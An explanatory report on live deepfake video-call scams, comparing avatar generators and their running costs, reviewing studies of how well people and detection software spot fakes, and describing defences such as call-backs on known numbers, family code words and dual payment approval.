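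Song and colleagues do not mention releasing their model, so a scammer may be unable to get it. But the researchers tested it against LiveAvatar, an open-source model that also generates a whole talking person from an image. LiveAvatar reached 21.94 frames a second. By 2026, public software could therefore generate full video from a photograph at nearly the frame rate of Characters, though on hardware that most scammers would have to rent.

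### How much of the difference shows on a call

Much of the extra detail in Runway's video would disappear on a typical call. If four people share a laptop screen 1,280 pixels wide, each window can be at most 640 × 360 pixels, a quarter of the pixels in a 720p picture. Omni-LiveAvatar's frames contain more pixels than such a window, and the meeting software would also compress the video, whichever system generated it.

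AVTR-1's limits on movement are harder to hide. The woman in Runway's demo stretched out both arms, which AVTR-1's avatars can't do. They can turn their heads and change expression, but their hands and shoulders stay fixed as in the portrait. The head also stays the same size and in the same position, so the avatar can't lean toward the camera. A victim might not notice this in a two-minute call with someone sitting at a desk, but it would look stranger in an hour-long meeting, or if the supposed grandson said he was walking through a hospital.

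The simpler method has an advantage for impersonation because AVTR-1 goes back to the stored portrait for every frame, so small errors in the face are less likely to build up. Kravtsov and colleagues used face-recognition software to score how well several avatars kept a person's identity on 184 videos of recorded conversations. AVTR-1 scored 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Avatar Forcing, the system by Ki and colleagues, scored 0.77, but the researchers had to run it past its normal 30-second limit, which may have lowered its score.

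AVTR-1 also moves while the other person talks. The researchers found a weak statistical link between the avatar's movements and the other person's speech, as they did for real listeners but not for avatars that couldn't hear the other person. This could make AVTR-1 more convincing than a looped recording of someone nodding, but the researchers did not ask whether viewers noticed the difference. None of these three research teams tested whether people on a video call would take the avatar for a human.

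### What an hour-long call would cost

Runway's help page limits a Characters session in a customer's own product to 30 minutes, so an hour-long call takes two sessions:

2 × ($0.02 + 300 × $0.02) = $12.04

The scammer would also have to explain a break of several seconds in the middle, while the second session started.

With AVTR-1 on a gaming PC, the main running cost would be the voice. Suppose the avatar speaks for half of the hour, at 150 words a minute and six characters a word, including spaces. That comes to 27,000 characters. Runway's price list charges five credits per 1,000 characters for ElevenLabs' v4 speech model, which gives an idea of the going rate:

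27 × $0.05 = $1.35

If the computer draws 0.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds eight cents an hour, for a total of $1.43. Software to interpret the victim's speech and write the replies would cost extra. The RTX 3070 launched at $499. At a saving of about $10.60 an hour compared with Characters, a scammer would recover that price after 47 hours of calls.

The main cost of running Omni-LiveAvatar is renting the H200. Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $4 an hour, the video and speech for an hour-long call would cost about $4. The software that writes the replies would be extra.

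| Route | What the figure covers | Cost of one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Runway's listed price for two sessions | $12.04 |
| AVTR-1 on a gaming PC the scammer owns | Speech and electricity | $1.43 |
| Omni-LiveAvatar on a rented H200 | GPU rental at an assumed $4 an hour | $4.00 |

Renting hardware to run something as demanding as Characters might not save money. Five GPUs at $4 an hour each would cost $20 an hour, more than Runway charges. Runway may pay less for its GPUs or run several sessions on them at once.

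These costs are trivial for a scammer hoping to steal millions from a company. They matter more in mass scams, where using Characters on every call would eliminate the small hourly profit that Heiding and colleagues estimated for AI voice calls. AVTR-1 might not, because scammers who automate phone calls already pay for speech, and adding a face would cost about eight cents an hour in electricity, plus the price of the graphics card. But an RTX 3070 can handle only one call at a time, so a hundred simultaneous video calls would require about a hundred cards.

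### What a scammer would still need

A small window can hide flaws in a face but not in a voice. AVTR-1 does not produce speech, and the released version connects to voice services from OpenAI and Cartesia, so a scammer who used it as supplied would still depend on companies that can close his account.

Omni-LiveAvatar produces its own speech, but not in a particular person's voice. The speech also gets worse over time. Software that predicts how natural listeners will find speech, on a scale of one to five, rated it 3.19 in five-second clips and 2.80 in minute-long ones. LTX-2, the slow model Omni-LiveAvatar came from, scored 3.54 on the short clips.

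Characters can copy a voice from a ten-second sample. The copy may sound like the grandson, but it won't reflect his habits, such as calling his grandmother by a nickname or never saying "hello" on the phone, unless the scammer has found out about them. That research could easily cost more than the video, which costs about a dollar for a five-minute call.

The scammer also needs a bank account ready to receive each payment. In the Arup case, the employee made 15 transfers. A bank may hold a suspicious payment even when the customer wants to make it, and a scammer whose account is frozen has to find another before the next call.

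## Whether live fakes are harder to detect than recorded ones

A live deepfake scam can still fail if the victim or software recognizes the fake in time. PetaPixel reported the view that live generation would make fakes even harder to spot. People and software detect fakes in different ways, so live fakes may be harder for only one of them to detect.

Nobody appears to have tested whether people find a live fake harder to spot than a recording of the same fake. There is more evidence about detection software. It has less time to work during a live call, but it can prompt the person on camera to do something unexpected, which isn't possible with a recording. Such prompts worked well for detecting face swaps in a small 2026 study. Detecting generated avatars is a different problem that researchers have studied much less.

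### How well people spot recorded fakes

Runway's *The Turing Reel* tested recorded clips two months before the San Jose demo. Its 1,043 participants each judged 20 clips, half real and half generated by Gen-4.5. They were right 57.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. According to The Information, Runway came up with the test when its own employees started having trouble telling the model's videos from real ones.

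For each fake, Runway gave Gen-4.5 the first frame of a real video and let it generate the rest. The clips lasted five seconds, and participants had up to 10 seconds to view each one. Runway always used the model's first attempt, whereas a forger could discard bad attempts.

Runway announced that less than 10% of people could tell the difference, which goes too far. It counted only the 99 participants who got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. The chance of doing that by guessing is 2.07%, so if everyone had guessed, the expected number would have been:

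1,043 × 0.0207 ≈ 22 people

The actual number was more than four times as high. The test is also so short that someone with a true accuracy of 65% would miss the cutoff about three times in four. Most participants were bad at the task, but the test can't show that 90% of them had no ability.

Participants scored 58% to 65% on clips of faces, hands and human actions, and 45% to 47% on clips of animals and architecture. The figures for human clips are the ones relevant to video calls. TechRadar's *Most people now can't separate AI videos from reality* reports that Runway's technology chief, Anastasis Germanidis, suggested uncanny details are most noticeable in videos of people.

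Accuracy was much higher in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), in which 195 young adults judged four videos each and were right 76% of the time. They recognized 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes. They were just as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, even though they misjudged more of the deepfakes.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Chen and Goh collected deepfakes from public sources such as YouTube, including face swaps and videos with altered lip movements. These may have been cruder than Gen-4.5's output. The clips showed public figures speaking, usually for less than a minute, so participants could listen to the voice and consider whether a politician would say such a thing. Runway's participants had only five seconds of video and no familiar speaker to judge.

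How often people detect a fake depends on its type, even when other conditions stay the same. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) showed 271 people silent five-second clips made with several methods. Participants caught 75% of the face swaps from a program called FaceFusion but only 47.5% of the clips from four newer systems that animate a talking head from audio. The researchers averaged the ratings for each clip, so these figures reflect a group's judgment, and one person watching alone would probably do worse.

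Knowing the face may not help much either. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026), participants watched silent clips of celebrities with no time limit. They accepted 26.68% of the manipulated clips as real, and 31.94% when the celebrity was well known. They spotted human look-alikes with 95.24% accuracy. A deepfake copies the features that distinguish a celebrity from a look-alike. But people know their relatives' faces and habits better than a celebrity's, so the result may not apply to families.

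| Study | Fakes | Viewing conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | Gen-4.5 clips that start from a real frame | Five-second clips, up to 10 seconds to view | 57.1% of answers correct |
| Chen and Goh | Altered videos of public figures | Usually under a minute, with sound | 76% of answers correct |
| Hasan and colleagues | Face swaps and talking heads | Five seconds, silent | 75% of FaceFusion clips caught, 47.5% of newer talking heads |
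| Arisoy and colleagues | Celebrity deepfakes | Silent, no time limit | 26.68% of fakes accepted |

In some tests, viewers have help that a scam victim would not have. *Avatar V* (2026), a paper on an avatar generator, describes a test in which people saw a generated clip next to the real recording it imitated and picked the real one 77.8% of the time. A victim on a call has nothing to compare the face with. Participants in all these studies were also looking for fakes, and a victim who believes a relative is in trouble usually isn't.

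### People in a live conversation

*The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) comes closest to a live test. The researchers recruited 200 people for a video call with a "study representative", which was actually an avatar generated by one of two companies, Tavus or HeyGen. They told the avatars' language models to pose as humans and lead the conversation. In some calls, the avatar interviewed the participant for a teaching job, and in others the two planned a birthday party or made up a story together.

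Afterward, 80.5% of participants said they had realized within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI. Another 13% said it took them 10 to 30 seconds, and 1% said they had never realized. This fits McDowell's view in March that few people would mistake Runway's avatars for humans.

But the researchers told participants that the avatar was an AI before asking when they had noticed. Some may have overstated how quickly they knew, because signs that seemed odd during the call would look obvious in hindsight. One participant who chose "over 5 minutes" described cues that had given the avatar away "from the very beginning".

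None of the participants talked to a human, so the study can't show how often people would have accused a real person of being an AI. The avatars also had stock faces that the participants had no reason to recognize. A familiar face might have made the participants less suspicious, or made small errors easier to see.

Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement (18% of the cues they reported), followed by the voice (16.1%) and facial expressions (11.3%). One person who had not noticed anything said glitches early in the call had been distracting. A scammer who blames glitches on a bad connection might benefit from the same distraction.

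*Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a test of AI systems that converse by speech. None of them passed as human. They understood what people said but fell short in tone, emotion and personality. These flaws would be easier to notice in a long conversation than in a five-second clip.

Live fakes could be harder or easier for people to spot than recorded ones. A live conversation gives the victim more time, a voice to listen to and a chance to ask questions, but it also occupies their attention, and they can't replay a suspicious moment. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same fake as a recording and in a live call, include some real humans, and ask for a judgment before revealing anything. Without such an experiment, the claim that live fakes are harder for people to detect remains untested.

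### What a live call changes for software

Most detection software is passive, meaning that it checks a video for signs of forgery, such as a blurred edge around a swapped face, without requiring the person on camera to do anything. It gives each video a score, and a higher score means the video is more likely to be fake.

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine video. An AUC of 1 means the detector ranks every fake above every genuine video, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

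Passive detectors have trouble with recordings too, because they often fail on fakes made by methods missing from their training data. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC. A detector that started with an AUC near 1 would fall to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. No commercial system in the test reached 90% accuracy.

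People are often better than detection software at spotting fake video. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, the averaged human ratings had an AUC of 0.931, compared with 0.725 for the best detector. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* reports a similar result from about 1,900 people, although the software did better on still images.

A live call makes the detector's job harder because it has to finish in time. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, measure this with a decision margin:

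decision margin = time of the victim's decision − time of the warning

If a victim sends money six minutes into a call, a warning at five minutes leaves one minute to stop the payment, but a warning at seven minutes is too late, even if it is correct. An employee who receives a suspicious recording can wait for the analysis before acting.

Compression can also remove the traces that a detector relies on. In *SynthForensics*, Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues (2026) found that heavy compression lowered the AUC of face-based detectors by an average of 23 points out of 100. Video calls and social media sites both compress video, so this problem affects recorded fakes as well as live ones.

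Other differences make live fakes easier to detect. The forger cannot fix a bad frame before the victim sees it, and must use software fast enough to keep up with the call. Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz (2025) note in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* that real-time face swaps still looked worse than those made after filming. A live fake also has to cope with whatever happens on the call, so a detector can use a challenge test, which involves asking the person on camera to do something unpredictable, such as turning their head, and examining the result.

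### The Brno test of requested gestures

The idea of using software to challenge a suspicious caller to perform an action goes back at least to *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023). A recording fails this test because its maker could not know which action the software would request. A live face swap is harder to catch because the false face follows the performer's movements, so the software also has to check whether the movement damages the picture.

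In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), Firc, Drtil and colleagues at Brno University of Technology in the Czech Republic tested which movements do this best. They recorded 108 live sessions with six volunteers, who appeared as themselves in 36 sessions, used DeepFaceLive in 36 and used FaceFusion in 36. DeepFaceLive relies on a model trained in advance for each face, while FaceFusion needs only a few photos. The volunteers impersonated 24 people, matched to them by gender and ethnic group to make the swaps more convincing.

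Each volunteer held still for the first two seconds of a session. The software then prompted them to perform several actions, usually six, in random order. These could include smiling, turning the head, covering one eye with a hand, or a combination such as covering the mouth while turning left. A passive detector called UCF, which had not been trained on either face-swap program, scored the video throughout.

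While the volunteers held still, the detector's AUC, the chance that it scored a random fake session higher than a random genuine one, was 0.878. The AUC rose to 0.988 when the researchers averaged the detector's scores across the requested actions. Using only the first five actions gave 0.987.

The results for each type of action were less impressive:

| Requested action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
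|---|---|---|
| Hold still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Change expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turn or lean the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Cover part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combine two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

No single type of action came close to 0.988, so combining several actions produced much of the improvement. Some of it may have come from having more video to average, whatever the volunteers were doing. The volunteers sat still for only two seconds, which was too short to show how much.

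FaceFusion was harder to detect when the person covered their face than when they sat still. The likely reason is a feature that recognizes objects in front of the face, such as a hand, and leaves them out of the swap. The researchers kept this feature on in every FaceFusion session, so they could not confirm that it caused the drop in detection. That drop was the only statistically clear difference in the table, and the researchers call it exploratory because they made eight such comparisons.

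People often recommend asking a suspicious caller to put a hand in front of their face. This result suggests the advice can go out of date as face-swap software improves. Firc and colleagues recommend using short, random sequences of actions and introducing new tests as attack tools change.

Live face swaps may be easier for software to detect than recorded ones. The UCF detector reached an AUC of 0.910 on live swaps in the Brno study while the volunteers sat still, and 0.782 when Hasan and colleagues ran it on recorded FaceFusion clips. This is weak evidence because the two studies used different people, cameras and FaceFusion settings.

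### Why most alarms would be false

The complete Brno system, which also checked whether the volunteer performed each action, accepted 2 of the 72 attack sessions (2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones (11.1%). With so few sessions, a few more could change these rates considerably. The researchers also left out sessions in which someone ran out of time, and did not record how many.

Even if the rates are accurate, false alarms would swamp the correct ones on ordinary calls, as they would with Runway's upload filter, because fakes are rare. Suppose a company uses the system on 100,000 calls, of which 100 are fake:

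fakes flagged = 100 × 0.972 ≈ 97

genuine calls flagged = 99,900 × 0.111 ≈ 11,100

share of flags that are right = 97 ÷ (97 + 11,100) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be right, even though the system caught nearly every fake. Staff who saw 114 false alarms for every correct one would probably start to ignore them. For half of the flags to be right, the system would have to reject only about 1 genuine user in 1,000, and a test with 36 genuine sessions is too small to show whether a system is that accurate.

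AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare fakes are. Ho and colleagues give an example with the same share of fakes, 1 call in 1,000, and a better defense that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of genuine calls. Only 8.3% of its interventions stop an attack. When 1 call in 100 is an attack, the figure rises to 47.6%.

A company could therefore make the Brno system's flags more reliable by using it only on riskier calls, such as requests for large payments. If 1% of those calls were fake, about 8% of the flags would be correct. That might be acceptable if a flag only led to a quick call back to the supposed caller, but not if it blocked the payment.

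### Delay as a sign of forgery

The Brno researchers also measured how long each action took the volunteers. All six took longer with a face swap, by a median of about one second. Across all actions, the median time was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. The extra time includes delays from processing each frame and from the virtual camera that fed the false picture into the call. It may also include repeated attempts, if the software did not recognize the gesture the first time.

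Classifying sessions by their average time alone gave an AUC of 0.732, meaning that a randomly chosen attack session would be slower than a randomly chosen genuine one about 73% of the time. Delay was most useful when the volunteers had to cover part of their face, with an AUC of 0.800. Covering the face hid some of FaceFusion's visible errors but made the delay more noticeable.

This signal would be harder to use on ordinary calls. A poor connection can delay an honest caller's response by a second, and some people take longer to understand an instruction. Firc and colleagues say each service would need to calibrate the signal for its own conditions. Attackers could also reduce the delay with faster hardware.

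*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) proposes measuring delay in the eyes, whose reactions people can't easily control. The test changes both the brightness of the screen and where the person has to look, in a random pattern, and a camera records how the eyes and pupils react. In a recording, the eyes would be reacting to some earlier pattern. In a live fake, they would react correctly but late:

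observed delay = normal human delay + time needed to generate the picture

The protocol's penalty grows with the square of the deviation from a normal delay, so an extra 200 milliseconds counts four times as much as an extra 100. The test therefore penalizes slow software heavily but small differences between people only lightly.

A conversational avatar takes much longer to respond, about two seconds for Characters. In the calls Barrington and colleagues recorded, the average delay was 3.79 seconds, and the longest pause was over 36 seconds.

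These pauses made up only 6.6% of the cues participants reported. One reason may be that the avatar spoke first, so many participants had made up their minds before it had to answer anything. Software could measure every pause in a call, but it would have to distinguish a slow avatar from a person who stops to think. The signal will also weaken as voice agents get faster.

### Tracking where the caller looks

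Gaze tracking doesn't require the caller to do anything, but it only works during a conversation. Kohler and colleagues based it on a predictable pattern in which listeners tend to watch the other person's face, while speakers look away more often. A face swap redraws the area around the eyes and can disturb this pattern.

The software uses the caller's face to estimate where on the screen the caller is looking. The screen shows video of the other person, so the software can measure the distance from the caller's gaze to six points on that person's face. It also records who is speaking. A neural network uses about a minute of these measurements to classify the caller as real or fake.

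The researchers recorded conversations, most of them about 11 minutes long, between 47 volunteers and members of their team. They then made two fake versions of each volunteer's video, one with DeepFaceLive and one with FaceShifter, which can work from a single photo. The detection software was right 82% of the time overall. It was right 99% of the time when the only fakes came from FaceShifter, and 73% of the time when they came from DeepFaceLive.

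The overall figure is less impressive than it looks because there were two fakes for every genuine video. If the test kept that ratio, a program that called everything fake would have been right 67% of the time. The 73% figure is probably the better guide to the threat because DeepFaceLive made the more convincing fakes.

More time improves detection a little. Combining ten overlapping segments raised accuracy on DeepFaceLive by about 2.4 percentage points but took nearly two minutes. Combining 60 segments raised it by about 7 points but took about seven minutes, and a scammer may have finished the call by then.

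The method is also fragile. Its estimate of where someone is looking was off by an average of 42 millimeters, which could easily be the distance between the other person's eyes and chin. Slight glare on a pair of glasses made the estimates wildly wrong. The software might classify people with crossed eyes or unusual social behavior as fake, because the study did not include enough of them. The conversations were live, but the researchers made the fakes afterward, so nobody used a face swap during a call.

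*Detection of Real-time DeepFakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (2022) describes an older method, in which software briefly shows a pattern on the shared screen and looks for its reflection in the caller's eyes. A face swap fails to reproduce the reflection that real eyes would show. In principle, this should also expose a generated avatar, which has no real eyes in front of a screen. The camera would need to capture the eyes in enough detail, which may be difficult on a compressed call.

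### Whether the same checks work on generated avatars

The Brno test depends on a human performer who obeys the request while the software has difficulty keeping the false face in place. A generated avatar has no performer, so if someone asks it to cover its mouth, the system has to interpret the request and generate the movement.

Some avatars can't cover their mouths when asked. AVTR-1, the system by Kravtsov and colleagues, has no step that turns an instruction into a gesture, and its hands don't move. A caller who agrees to cover his mouth but keeps both hands still would fail the test immediately, and no one would need to analyze the picture.

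Other systems are closer to passing a test in which the victim asks the caller to do something. With a model like the one in the San Jose demo, a scammer could listen to the request and type it in as a prompt. InteractiveAvatar already performs simple actions in response to speech. These models generate the whole image, so there is no pasted face to slip when the head turns. They could make other mistakes, such as giving a hand the wrong number of fingers, but a detector trained on face swaps might miss those.

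Nobody appears to have published a version of the Brno experiment with generated avatars, so its AUC of 0.988 is little evidence of how well they can be detected. There also appears to be no published test of gaze tracking on avatars. An avatar's gaze has no natural connection to what is on a screen, which might make the avatar easier to detect, but a model trained on real conversations could learn to make it look away while speaking.

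Leotta and colleagues made 20,445 short videos to test passive detectors on fully generated people. They used open-source models, including Self Forcing and Helios, which generate video piece by piece as live systems do. Face-based detectors scored 13 to 55 AUC points lower on these videos than on an older collection of altered videos, with an average drop of 27. Further training on the new videos closed the gap but made the detectors worse on the older ones. Most detectors seemed to need different clues for the two kinds of fake.

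These clips lasted four to six seconds, but the same weakness appeared in live conversations. Barrington and colleagues ran existing detectors on their recorded calls and reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it wrongly flags real people. Guessing gives a rate of 50%.

| Detector type | Best detector | Error rate on HeyGen avatars | Error rate on Tavus avatars |
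|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Desklib | 8% | 23% |
| Audio | DF-Arena-1B | 23% | 26% |
| Video | GenConViT-VAE | 33% | 72% |

The video detector performed worst. On Tavus avatars, it did worse than guessing because it tended to rate real humans as more likely to be fake than the avatars. Even its better error rate of 33% would mean missing 33 of the 100 fakes in the earlier example and flagging about 33,000 genuine calls.

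The text detector did best because it ignored the picture and checked whether the avatar's words read like a language model's output. It would therefore have no advantage against a scammer who writes the replies himself and has the avatar speak them.

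## Checking a caller's identity outside the call

In a separate-channel check, the person who receives a request confirms it through a contact route that the caller did not supply and does not control. The check works the same way against a recorded fake, a face swap or a generated avatar because it does not depend on anyone judging the video.

Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, argues that companies should protect the victim's decision instead of concentrating on detecting fakes. Ashraf, who runs a marketing and AI company, recommends waiting at least five minutes before acting on a high-value request, calling a number stored in advance, and getting approval from two people. Ashraf bases the argument partly on a claim that people detect deepfakes with 55.5% accuracy, attributing the figure to a meta-analysis but citing a single 2021 experiment. But the case for checking through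 a separate channel doesn't depend on the exact figure. Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, explains that an attacker would have to compromise two independent channels at once.

US authorities give similar advice. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) tells people to "independently identify a phone number for the person and call". FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, says in *Deepfakes and Vishing* (2026) to "always verify through a different, trusted channel" when a request involves money, account access or sensitive information. Both also list visual clues to look for, so they treat outside checks as an addition to detection.

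### Calling back on a known number

Suppose Nadia, who works in accounts, gets a message from the finance director's account on a messaging app. The message links to a video call, where a live deepfake of the director tells her that an acquisition will collapse unless she sends $400,000 to a new bank account within the hour. The caller says the deal is confidential, so she must not discuss it.

Nadia could hang up and call the director at the number listed in the company directory. If the real director answers and knows nothing about an acquisition, the scam fails even if the fake was convincing.

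The call-back fails if she uses a number the scammer gave her. In one case in the Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report*, someone posing as a client emailed a company new bank details. Staff called the number in the email, and the person who answered confirmed the details. The company avoided a loss only by luck. Its system failed to record the new details, so the first payment went to the real client. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire transfer, but the fraudster's account couldn't accept wires and the money came back.

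Caller ID is no safer, so the FBI (2025) advises people to ignore it, hang up and call the correct number themselves. Even an online search can lead to a fake site. In July 2026, the FBI warned that scammers had copied its complaint center's website and promoted the copy with a deepfake of a senior FBI leader. It recommends typing the real address directly, because sponsored search results are usually imitations. For calls about a bank account, the FCC, the US communications regulator, suggests calling the number on the back of the card.

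Voice cloning alone doesn't defeat a call-back to the director's known number, because a scammer would also have to redirect the number, steal the phone or control the company's phone system to answer. The trade publication SecureWorld, in *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), therefore goes too far when it warns that voice cloning has made such calls unreliable. Ashraf predicts that criminals will try to intercept more of these calls as companies adopt them, but gives no count of cases so far. SecureWorld's warning does apply if Nadia accepts an incoming call as confirmation because the voice sounds right.

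### Why the second channel must be independent

Nadia might instead reply in the messaging app and ask whether the director really wants the transfer. If a scammer has hijacked the director's account, the scammer will receive her question and answer yes. The answer would seem to confirm the request because it comes from the director's genuine account.

The FaceStealer hackers lock owners out of the accounts they hijack, according to the FBI. Account theft is common outside that scheme too. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint alert from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that Russian intelligence services gained access to thousands of individual accounts. They either took over an account and shut the owner out, or linked their own device to it so that both they and the owner could read and send messages. With a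 linked device, the real director might see Nadia's question, but the attacker could reply first.

Switching to another app may not be enough. The FaceStealer hackers have hijacked accounts on Telegram, LinkedIn, Slack and Discord, and someone who controls the director's computer may control several of the director's accounts. *FaceStealer Scam* (Stone, 2026) summarizes the FBI's advice to call or text the supposed sender of a Telegram invitation. A call is safer than a text, because in the Association for Financial Professionals' figures on mobile fraud, 36% of companies had received fraudulent texts from a known number on a compromised phone.

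A new account can also be unsafe. In a later alert, the FBI and CISA explain that attackers who have stolen a user's backup recovery key could use it to take over the user's replacement account, unless the user generates a new key. If Nadia gets a message from the director's old account telling her to use a new one, she should confirm the change by phone or in person.

### Family and workplace passwords

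A family password is a word or phrase that relatives agree on in advance and ask for when a call seems suspicious. It doesn't need a second channel, because the test is whether the caller knows the password. The FBI recommends that families have one, and the National Cybersecurity Alliance suggests that coworkers do too.

If Nadia and the director have a password, she can ask for it during the video call. A live fake can respond, but the scammer behind it still has to know the password. He may try to avoid answering by acting offended, blaming the connection or asking Nadia to say it first. If the director once sent her the password in a chat, a scammer who has hijacked the account can look it up. They should therefore agree on the password in person, keep it out of messages, and change it after either of them says it to a caller who might be fake.

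*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at a US independent living facility. Many already had code words with their families or called relatives to verify suspicious information. One woman described a caller who claimed to be her grandson. He hung up when she told him she had three grandsons and asked which one he was.

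The participants also pointed out that calling a relative doesn't help if the relative can't be reached, and that a password only helps someone suspicious enough to ask for it. Some had tried ignoring all unknown callers, but then missed important information such as urgent medical notifications.

Software could check every call, so people wouldn't have to be suspicious first. *CallShield* (2026) describes a system in which two people's phones share a secret key in advance. During a voice call, the caller's phone uses the key to compute a code and sends the code through the audio channel for the other phone to verify. Unlike a spoken password, the key itself never passes over the call. The system authenticates the phone rather than the person holding it, so it wouldn't expose a thief who had stolen and unlocked the director's phone. It also can't verify calls from anyone who hasn't exchanged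 keys with the recipient.

### Second approvers and bank delays

Nadia's company could require another employee to approve any large payment. The bank PNC recommends dual approval for significant transactions. If each approver also verifies the request separately, as Ashraf advises, a scammer has to deceive two people.

The benefit depends on that separation. Suppose each employee makes the call-back 60% of the time, and their decisions are independent. The chance that neither does is:

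0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

With one employee, the chance would be 40%. But if the second approver signs because Nadia says she has just seen the director on video, it stays at 40%. A scammer could also invite both employees to the same fake meeting, as the Arup thieves filled theirs with deepfakes of familiar colleagues.

Approvers can also check the wrong thing. One company told the Association for Financial Professionals that a scammer had taken over a supplier's mailbox and sent fake invoices that passed every normal approval step. An invoice from the supplier's real address can look correct to any number of approvers. Checking who owns the destination bank account addresses this more directly, though it would not help Nadia if the scammer had opened an account in the name of the company he told her to pay.

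A bank can give another chance to stop the transfer. It might notice that the payment is unusually large and goes to a new account, then hold it while someone contacts the company. Even a hold of a few hours could run past the scammer's deadline and give Nadia time to reach the real director. But if the bank asks only Nadia, she may confirm the payment because she believes it is real. The scammer may also have told her to expect the question and to describe the transfer as routine. Holds delay legitimate payments too, so banks can't use them for every transfer.

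The FBI says that asking the bank for a recall as quickly as possible after money has been sent may reduce or eliminate the loss. The Association for Financial Professionals found that, among companies that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 30% recovered more than three-quarters of the lost funds and 20% recovered nothing.

### Verified accounts in meeting software

Meeting software can require participants to sign in and can label people from outside the company. If Nadia's company admits only signed-in employees to internal meetings, a scammer who has only the link can't join as the director. The same rule would probably keep out a Runway character.

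This protection doesn't work when the scammer runs the meeting. The hackers can display any name or verification badge on FaceStealer's imitation meeting pages, which have addresses such as "teams.livemeet.us". They often leave the link out of the calendar invitation and send it shortly before the meeting, which gives targets little time to examine it. David says this also keeps the hackers' servers hidden for longer. In *The 6 stages of FaceStealer*, FBI official Patrick Grandy tells Matthews (2026) that the scheme "exploits our trust in ubiquitous video conference platforms".

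The FBI advises people to open the official app themselves and enter the meeting code. Nadia would then reach the real service or find that the meeting doesn't exist. But if the scammer has stolen the director's work account, the real service would show the scammer as a verified employee. Signing in proves only that someone controls the account, so Nadia would still need to call the director.

### Why a convincing face could still matter

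These checks protect only people who carry them out. Scammers use urgency and fear to keep victims from checking, and a live fake may help by giving victims a face to trust instead of making a phone call. The FBI says scammers generate video of supposed executives and police officers for real-time chats, and make videos to "prove" that an online contact is a real person.

Ashraf calls deliberately shortening the time for verification "decision compression". Ashraf argues that in the Arup case, interrupting a confidential meeting to verify the participants would have seemed unprofessional. A live fake could add to this pressure. If Nadia says she wants to call back, the false director can look hurt, say he is about to board a plane and remind her that she can see him.

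The effect on losses could be large even if the check itself works as well as before:

share of scams stopped = share of employees who check × share of those checks that work

Suppose call-backs expose 95% of fake requests. If 60% of employees call back, the company stops 57% of the scams. If a live face persuades some employees to skip the call and the call-back rate falls to 40%, the company stops only 38%, and successful scams rise from 43 to 62 in every 100. These figures are invented, and researchers would have to measure how much a live face changes the call-back rate.

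A company can reduce this risk by making the check compulsory. If its payment system won't release $400,000 until a second employee has called the director, persuading Nadia is not enough to get the money. Managers also have to accept the delay when the request is real, or employees will learn to work around the rule. FINRA lists pushback against verification as a warning sign, so Nadia has reason to be more suspicious if the director objects.

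Families have no payment system that can enforce such a rule. A grandmother who believes she is looking at her frightened grandson has to decide to ask for the password while the caller begs her to hurry. So the warning about live video is more persuasive for families than for companies with strict payment controls.

### Evidence on use and effect

Few families seem to use code words. In Malwarebytes' *2026 AI Scams* (2026), a survey of 1,500 adults in the US, the UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 81% worried about someone stealing their family's likeness, but only 18% had created a family code word. Malwarebytes sells security software and benefits from public concern about scams, but that wouldn't obviously lead it to understate how many families have code words. The survey didn't measure how many people would remember the word, or ask for it, during a frightening call.

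According to Shapefin's *Trustpair report reveals AI-powered fraud accelerates*, 32% of surveyed companies check suppliers' bank details continuously or in real time, while 13% have no process for validating them. Trustpair sells account validation, so these findings also help market its product. The figures don't measure how many companies call back before making an urgent transfer to a new account.

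Such rules would be useful even if live deepfakes remained rare, because calling the real director exposes a fraudulent email just as well as a deepfake. Of the companies that experienced payments fraud in 2025, 70% named fraudulent email as a source and 7% reported a deepfake attempt, according to the Association for Financial Professionals.

Some evidence suggests that outside contact can interrupt a scam. SecureWorld reports that an FBI program called Operation Level Up notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and that 78% of them had not known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the notifications prevented $225.8 million in losses, or about $60,000 per person, though this depends on how much the victims would otherwise have sent. The FBI also initiated the contact, so the result doesn't show that potential victims would check a caller's identity on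 their own.

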